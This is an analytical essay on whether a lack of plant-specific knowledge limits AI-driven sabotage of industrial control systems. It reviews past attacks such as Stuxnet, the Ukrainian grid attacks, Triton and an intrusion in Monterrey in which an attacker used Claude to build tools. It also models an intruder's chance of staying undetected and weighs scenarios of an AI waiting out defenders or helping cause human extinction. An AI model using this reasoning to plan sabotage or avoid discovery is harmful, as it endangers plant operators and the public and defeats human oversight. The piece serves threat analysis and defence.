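Researchers at Claroty, an Israeli company that sells security for industrial systems, used AI to repeat about six months of research on industrial refrigeration in 28 minutes, ynet reports. Unlike the first team, they already knew that the research had succeeded and what it had found. The result is still relevant to the attack in France, since the attackers could have done similar research on the product without entering a shop.

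Recorded Future also counted nearly 3,000 servers running ARTEX, twice as many as a month earlier. ARTEX is an open-source AI agent that can carry out much of a break-in on its own. Nobody can tell from a count of servers how many intrusions they have carried out, or whether any involved a control system. When Robert Lee of Dragos briefed journalists in Japan on 20 November, he still used Monterrey as his example of AI leading an attacker towards industrial equipment, according to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*.

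### Which stages AI has shortened

AI has demonstrably shortened only the first of the four stages between network access and physical damage. The best evidence is from Monterrey, where the recovered files contain the tools that Claude wrote and rewrote during the intrusion. Even there, Claude saved time mostly after the initial break-in, by exploring the network, building tools and finding a way towards the control system. Gambit found that the attacker had broken into several of the campaign's other victims by hand.

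AI has probably also shortened the second stage, in which attackers gain the ability to change a controller. The August advisory is direct evidence that attackers use AI to write scripts for this purpose, but it does not measure the time saved. Forescout's laboratory work on a WAGO controller suggests that AI, with human guidance, can also help with other manufacturers' products.

No public case shows AI shortening the work of disrupting or damaging a plant. This may be partly because such help is hard to detect. Investigators in Monterrey had the attacker's own files, but those in France had to start from the controllers, and they can't tell from a changed defrost setting whether the person who chose it spent months studying refrigeration or asked a chatbot.

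## What the cases show about missing plant knowledge as a limit on AI

Attacks on control systems have differed widely in how long they took to prepare and in what the attackers had to know about the plant. Most of the preparation times below are minimums.

| Attack | Access to effect | Source of plant knowledge | Rehearsal | Errors | Result | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz (Stuxnet), 2007–2010 | unknown; the code itself waited 13 to 30 days | unknown; insiders, stolen documents or suppliers suspected | probable, on real centrifuges | none known | probably up to 1,000 centrifuges lost | replaced by early 2010 |
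| Ukraine, December 2015 | more than six months | labelled control-room screens | probable, on converters | none known | 225,000 customers without power, converters broken | hours; networks still limited two months later |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | seven weeks to eleven months | exploration of the network | partial | relay tool failed | part of Kyiv without power | just over an hour |
| Petro Rabigh (Triton), 2017 | about a year | exploration of the network | probable, on one controller | code stopped the plant twice | refinery units shut down | more than a week |
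| Ukraine, April 2022 | at least 51 days | reconnaissance of eight substations | unknown | computers erased too early | defenders stopped it | not needed |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | more than three months | installed control-room software | unknown | none known | power cut | less than a day |
| Unitronics controllers, 2023 | unknown | none needed | none needed | none known | defaced screens, 180 Irish households without water | two days in Ireland |
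| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | at least three weeks | installers' habits, factory passwords | unknown; firmware prepared beforehand | some passwords wrong | remote control lost at 30 farms, RTUs broken | not published |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | 11 days | scans, probably the control-room page | none known | missed a group of motor drives | turbine stopped | not published |
| Monterrey, 2026 | no effect; gateway found within hours | AI model, vendor's manuals | none | guessed passwords failed | stolen data only | not needed |
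| French refrigerators, 2026 | unknown | knowledge of the product | unknown | none known | fires, spoiled food | not published |

Disruption took little site-specific knowledge, and the Unitronics intruders needed none. Stuxnet's developers had to understand one plant in great detail because they wanted to break machines that had their own protection.

The French refrigerators and the compressors that an intruder destroyed at an Israeli food producer do not fit this pattern. In both cases, a changed setting and general knowledge of refrigeration were enough to cause lasting damage, and apparently no separate device stopped the equipment in time. The amount of site knowledge an attacker needs to cause damage therefore seems to depend on whether the equipment is independently protected and whether it is the same at every site.

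Eleven cases are a small sample, and only three may have involved an attempt to break heavily protected equipment: Stuxnet, the relay tool in Kyiv, and Triton. Stuxnet probably succeeded. The other two apparently failed because of errors in code, before the attackers had to understand the process. There is no case in which attackers with working tools demonstrably failed to cause damage because they misunderstood the plant. The belief that missing plant knowledge stops attackers therefore rests mostly on experiments and on how much Stuxnet's developers had to know.

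Analysts can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. Schneider's specialists at first found nothing very unusual after the June shutdown at Petro Rabigh, and staff at the Polish heating plant blamed a contractor, so other attacks may have passed as breakdowns. Intruders who gave up because they could not understand a plant are probably also missing from the count or mistaken for ordinary spies. Nobody knows which group is larger, so a full count could make plants look either easier or harder to attack.

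Human teams carried out all of these attacks, although the Monterrey intruder relied heavily on AI. A team may spend months in a network because it is waiting for orders or working on other victims, so the length of its stay does not show how long it took to learn about the plant. For example, the files for the October 2022 attack in Ukraine were ready nearly three weeks before the attackers used them.

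### The argument in four steps

The case for missing plant knowledge as a limit on AI runs as follows:

1. An attacker who wants a particular physical effect needs site-specific knowledge.
2. Published text does not contain that knowledge, so an AI model cannot have learned it in training.
3. Collecting it takes long reconnaissance.
4. Long reconnaissance is likely to be discovered.

If all four claims are true, a plant's defenders will usually find an AI intruder before it has collected enough information to cause the intended damage.

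Natanz is the best support for the first claim. *PLCBench* adds a little support, because agents that had changed a relevant variable in the four linked tanks still failed in two runs out of three, even though the researchers had described the process to them. The refrigerators count against the claim, as does the experiment in which Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues needed only an abstract diagram to stop a simulated chemical plant quickly. The claim holds when the attacker wants to choose an effect precisely, hide it or make it last against working safeguards, but it is false for physical effects in general.

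In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, partly because much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but have not written it down. They argue that developers therefore have to learn by putting AI systems to work and correcting them, sector by sector and sometimes organisation by organisation. Narayanan wrote in slides published by the World Bank that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing. The filters taped over Millstone's fire dampers are an example of something no model could have learned about from the internet.

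An AI inside a plant's network can add to what it learned in training by reading project files, operators' screens and controllers' programs, which describe that plant. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) quotes Rob Joyce, who once led the NSA's hacking team, as saying that his people took the time to know a network better than its designers did. The intruders could see what was running, which could differ from what the designers had meant to install. An AI on the network would still not see hand valves and overflow pipes.

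Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about AI products for organisations and left military AI out of their analysis. Their point about unwritten knowledge applies to sabotage better than their point about slow progress. Commercial products have to work every day, and society limits experiments that might hurt people, whereas a saboteur may need to succeed only once and doesn't ask permission to experiment.

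It is less clear how long the reconnaissance has to take. Lohn notes that the stages of an attack often depend on one another, so a whole campaign stays slow if any one stage does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, accept a version of this in an online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* In their example, a shopper spends two hours riding a horse to the store and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. They add that greater intelligence would let an AI learn more from each experiment and run more of them at once.

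The same arithmetic applies to a plant. Suppose a human team spends 26 weeks on its target, with 23 spent reading files, matching signals to equipment and writing tools, and three spent watching the process through its ordinary changes in demand. An AI that does the first part in one week needs four weeks in all. Thinking faster cannot bring the total below three weeks, because the changes in demand happen at their own pace. A data historian with a year of readings would remove much of the wait.

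The evidence on whether defenders discover intruders is mixed. The intruders of April 2022 left many signs that staff could have noticed, and the shutdowns at Petro Rabigh eventually exposed the attackers there. Yet intruders went unnoticed for more than 300 days at Littleton, and perhaps for nine months at the large Polish heating plant. Lohn points out that defenders can watch almost anything on their own networks, but that smaller organisations lack the staff to interpret it around the clock.

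### What speed is worth

If an intruder has the same chance *p* of discovery every week, the chance of staying hidden for *n* weeks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an intruder has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered each week, cutting a campaign from 26 weeks to four reduces the total risk of discovery from about 41 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁶) to about 8 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴). The 2 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has published a measured rate for industrial networks.

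The calculation assumes that working faster does not make an intruder easier to detect. An AI that does six months of exploring in a month sends more requests and copies more files each week. If that raised the weekly chance of discovery to about 12 per cent, the chance of staying hidden for four weeks would be 0.88⁴, or 60 per cent, and speed would no longer be an advantage.

According to Lohn, an AI intruder might be conspicuous because it has to run a small model on the victim's machines or send data out to a larger one, and either may set off an alarm. Defenders can run large models on their own computers. They can also slow an intruder down, for example by holding large file transfers until a person approves them. These measures would hinder an AI trying to copy a plant's whole data historian, but would do much less against one that reads a few labelled screens, as the 2015 intruders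 did in Ukraine.

Faster preparation also changes when an attack is possible. According to Lohn, some analysts think Russia's hackers achieved little at the start of the 2022 invasion because they had too little time to prepare. A state that needs a year to learn a refinery has to break in long before it knows whether it will want to attack. If it needed only four weeks, it could wait until a crisis had begun before breaking in, and defenders would have less time to detect the intrusion.

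### Objections and replies

The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could simply wait, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans once people had lost control. Discovery would no longer matter then, because nobody could act on it. Until then, an intruder that waits risks being found. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent a week, the chance of staying hidden falls to 35 per cent after one year and 12 per cent after two. What the intruder has learned also goes out of date, as it did when Iran changed the layout of its centrifuge cascades.

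These figures are too favourable to the defenders because some plants are much better guarded than others. Suppose half of all plants never find an intruder and the other half have a 4 per cent chance each week, so that the average still starts at 2 per cent. After two years, the intruder would remain hidden in about 51 per cent of plants, nearly all of them plants that never find anyone. An attacker with no particular target can choose such plants, where waiting carries little risk.

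Another objection is that an AI can learn by trial. The agents in *PLCBench* were told to change one value or a small group of values at a time, read the result back, and then check how the process responded. This worked in just under a third of the runs, but each run began from a fresh reset. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed. A working plant is more like the road, because mistakes have consequences that somebody may notice.

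An AI could practise on a simulation, but the simulation would include only what the attacker already knew about the plant. It also can't run many experiments at once on a single plant, because there is only one process to disturb. One failed trial doesn't always end an attack, though. The attackers at Petro Rabigh stopped part of the plant in June 2017 and were still active there in August.

Many copies of an AI can also study many plants at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that learning may have to happen separately in different organisations, which they think limits rapid, parallel learning. They are right about details specific to one plant, since knowing the position of a hand valve in one refinery doesn't help in the next. But separate learning can still happen simultaneously if labour is cheap, and copies of an AI model may be much cheaper than teams of engineers.

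Discovery is a greater problem for an attacker who is in many plants at once. With the same 2 per cent weekly chance of discovery at each plant, an intruder in ten plants has a 45 per cent chance of staying hidden in all of them for four weeks, and a 0.5 per cent chance for 26 weeks. One discovery can expose the others, because defenders share what they find, often automatically. Attacking many targets is more useful to someone who needs only one success. Lohn gives the example of an attacker who wants to cause havoc in an area and attacks the police station, the dam, the electric grid and the fire department together, so that at least one of them is likely to fail in time.

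People can supply plant knowledge that is missing from the network. Spies, doctored parts and stolen documents are all suspected sources for Stuxnet, and suppliers and installers hold files on many sites. The objection that an AI could get the knowledge from people is largely correct, but it describes an AI that has more than network access. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An attacker may not need it to, because an engineer who answers a technical question from someone posing as a supplier gives up nothing he values, and people have long fallen for such messages. Each message also risks discovery, since somebody may become suspicious and report it.

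The hardest objection to answer is that crude disruption may be enough. The cases repeatedly show that an attacker who wants to embarrass a government, spoil food or stop a town's pumps for a day needs little understanding of the plant's process, so a lack of that knowledge does not protect against such attacks. Different passwords at each site, controllers that are not reachable from the internet, and up-to-date backups of the controllers' programs all help, regardless of how much the attacker knows.

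### One site and a whole country

Crude disruption at one site usually ended within hours or days. To harm a country for longer, an attacker has to stop many sites and keep them stopped. Suppose an attacker wants to keep 200 waterworks out of service for 30 days, and each owner needs two days to restart by hand. That would take 15 successful attacks on each site, or 3,000 in total, and the owners will disconnect their controllers after the first few. If the attacker could break pumps that take 30 days to replace, 200 attacks would be enough. The knowledge needed for physical damage therefore matters far more in an attack on a whole country than in an attack on a single site, unless the same wrong setting can ruin one widely sold piece of equipment everywhere.

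Grids are partly an exception, because a disturbance at a few points can spread. To cause a long outage, a network attacker would still have to identify those points and break the equipment there, because staff can reclose breakers by hand, as they did in Ukraine. Lohn warns that owners may lose this ability as they hand more work to AI, because systems may no longer have manual controls and staff may forget how to use the ones that remain. An attacker would then need less knowledge to cause a long outage.

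Defenders' spending also affects how far an attack can spread. In a simple model of attacks through software flaws, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that growing investment by both sides helps the attacker when both spend little and the defender when both spend a lot. This result does not hold for every kind of conflict. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that they found wide variation between military technologies, with missiles probably favouring the attacker.

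Plant knowledge seems likely to favour the defender as spending grows, because owners can inspect their own pipes, talk to their staff and put a separate safety switch on a tank. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies invest in defence, since an attacker who spends something has an advantage over a defender who spends nothing. Many small waterworks spend almost nothing. AI could reduce the cost of defending them, for example by helping to write a plant's missing records. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that AI built for defence can also speed up attacks. A tool that reconstructs a plant's layout from its files would also help an intruder.

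The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, considered a much larger harm in a 2025 report on whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, lists four things an AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without people. His examples of physical systems are nuclear launch systems and chemical manufacturing infrastructure. He doesn't discuss how much an AI would have to learn about each one. His team excluded any catastrophe short of extinction, so its conclusions have little bearing on a long national blackout.

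Missing plant knowledge would be a much greater obstacle in one of RAND's scenarios, in which an AI secretly arranges the production of a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases. The AI would have to keep chemical works running for a long time, which takes more knowledge than stopping them. It would need to know which valves stick and which pumps trip in cold weather, and it would need a way to repair them. At present, people do those repairs and maintain the power stations and data centres that AI models run on. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND's researchers thought this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down if enough people died.
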